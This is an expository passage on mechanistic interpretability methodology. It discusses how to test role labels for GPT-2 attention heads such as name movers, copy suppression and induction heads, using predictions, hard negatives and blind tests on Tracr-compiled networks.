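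Hase and colleagues' results show why a successful edit alone would have been weak evidence. The comparison is stronger evidence because the claim about the component's role implied in advance which edits would fail, and on what kind of test. Guo and colleagues had identified the lookup layers for the sports facts by finding where probes became much more accurate at reading the sport. That finding was only correlational, so the later tests added new evidence.

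### What "name mover" predicts

The label "name mover" likewise goes beyond the patching results behind it. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, an online guide to judging claims in the field, separates the claim that head 9.9 is in the circuit from the claim that it is a name mover. It calls the slide from one to the other the field's most common silent overclaim. Patching shows that the head matters on the "Mary and John" sentences. It doesn't tell us what the head would do if it attended to "John", or on a sentence about colours. A role label does, and rival labels give different answers:

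| New test | "Copies the name it attends to" | "Copies any word it attends to" | "Picks the unrepeated name" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the head attend to "John" | Raises "John" | Raises "John" | Does not raise "John" |
| Make it attend to "red" in a list of colours | Does not raise "red" | Raises "red" | Does not raise "red" |

All three labels fit the finding that the head raises the score for "Mary" on ordinary task sentences. Wang and colleagues' copying test, which used the head's weights, was close to the test in the first row, and its result counts against the third label. Evidence on the second row has to come from other tasks. The finding about copying from lists of options in GPT-2 medium favours the second label.

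A head's weights show what it would do with any input, including inputs it never receives, while its activations show what it does on the inputs tested. For example, a head's weights could copy names perfectly even though the head almost never attends to a name. The guide therefore treats a claim as much stronger when both kinds of evidence support it. By that standard, Wang and colleagues had a better case for the name movers than for the duplicate token heads.

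A label for what a component does should also help explain the model's mistakes. Suppose head 9.9 is labelled as copying the name it attends to, and GPT-2 small answers "John" when the correct answer is "Mary". If the head pushes the model towards "John", it should be attending to "John". If it is attending to "Mary" instead, the label is wrong or incomplete. If the head pushes the model towards "Mary", the mistake comes from elsewhere in the model.

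### A label that changed

Wang and colleagues called head 10.7 a negative name mover because it lowers the score of the name it attends to. Callum McDougall and colleagues later studied the head on ordinary text in *Copy Suppression* (2023) and concluded that names were only a special case. When earlier layers favour a word that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that word's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it should lower the score of a second "love".

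The new label covers the original results and makes predictions about text without names. It also implies that the head should do little when earlier layers don't favour any word that has already appeared. McDougall and colleagues supported it with evidence from the weights and reported that this mechanism explains 76.9% of the head's effect. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* objects to calling copy suppression the head's "main role", and describes the 76.9% as coverage of a curated set of prompts. The original paper presents the figure as a share of the head's impact, which makes "main role" a reasonable description. The remaining 23% is unexplained, so the head may also do other things.

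The label "induction head" has broader support. According to the same guide, a 2022 study by Catherine Olsson and colleagues linked it to attention patterns, the way heads combine, the model's behaviour and changes during training, and found such heads in several families of models. Each link could have failed separately. But Redwood's test showed that the simplest account of what these heads compute was badly incomplete, so a well-supported label can still leave out much of the computation.

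### What would settle a role claim

A claim about a component's role is much easier to test if researchers write down its predictions before running new experiments. The scale that Lamsiyah and colleagues set out for descriptions of sparse autoencoder features would also suit attention heads. A label has weak support if it fits only selected examples, better support if it predicts activity on unseen examples, both positive and negative, and stronger support if its predictions also hold for "hard negatives", which closely resemble the positive cases but lack the relevant property.

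For a name mover, the words "May" and "June" would make good hard negatives. They are names in "May and June went to the store" and months in "The meeting moved from May to June". A researcher who thinks the head is specific to names could predict that it will copy "June" in the first kind of sentence and not in the second. She could also predict how much the logits will change when she redirects the head's attention, and state how many failures would make her give up the label. Someone who thinks the head copies any word would make different predictions, so the two could agree on the experiment beforehand.

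Passing such tests would not rule out an error, since nobody can look up the right answer for a trained language model. Jonas and Kording recommend trying methods first on systems whose workings are known. Interpretability researchers can do this with Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues published in 2023. It turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the role of every component is known.

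A demanding version of this test would be blind. One group would compile the networks, and another would receive the weights without the programs, assign a role to each component and predict the results of new interventions. The first group could include pairs of networks that give the same outputs by different algorithms, so that the second group couldn't succeed by guessing the algorithm from the task. The score should depend on how many roles the second group gets right, because finding the important components is separate and often easier.

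Compiled networks may still be too simple a test. Components hardly interacted in most of the ones that Vaidvanathan and colleagues checked, whereas interactions cause much of the difficulty in GPT-2. Qian and colleagues avoided this problem by planting facts in an ordinary language model, but they knew only where the facts were, not how the model used them. If a method assigns the wrong roles to components in a network with a known algorithm, that is strong evidence against trusting its labels elsewhere. Even if the roles are right, the method's labels for a trained model still need to be tested by the predictions they make, because the network with the known algorithm was an easier case.
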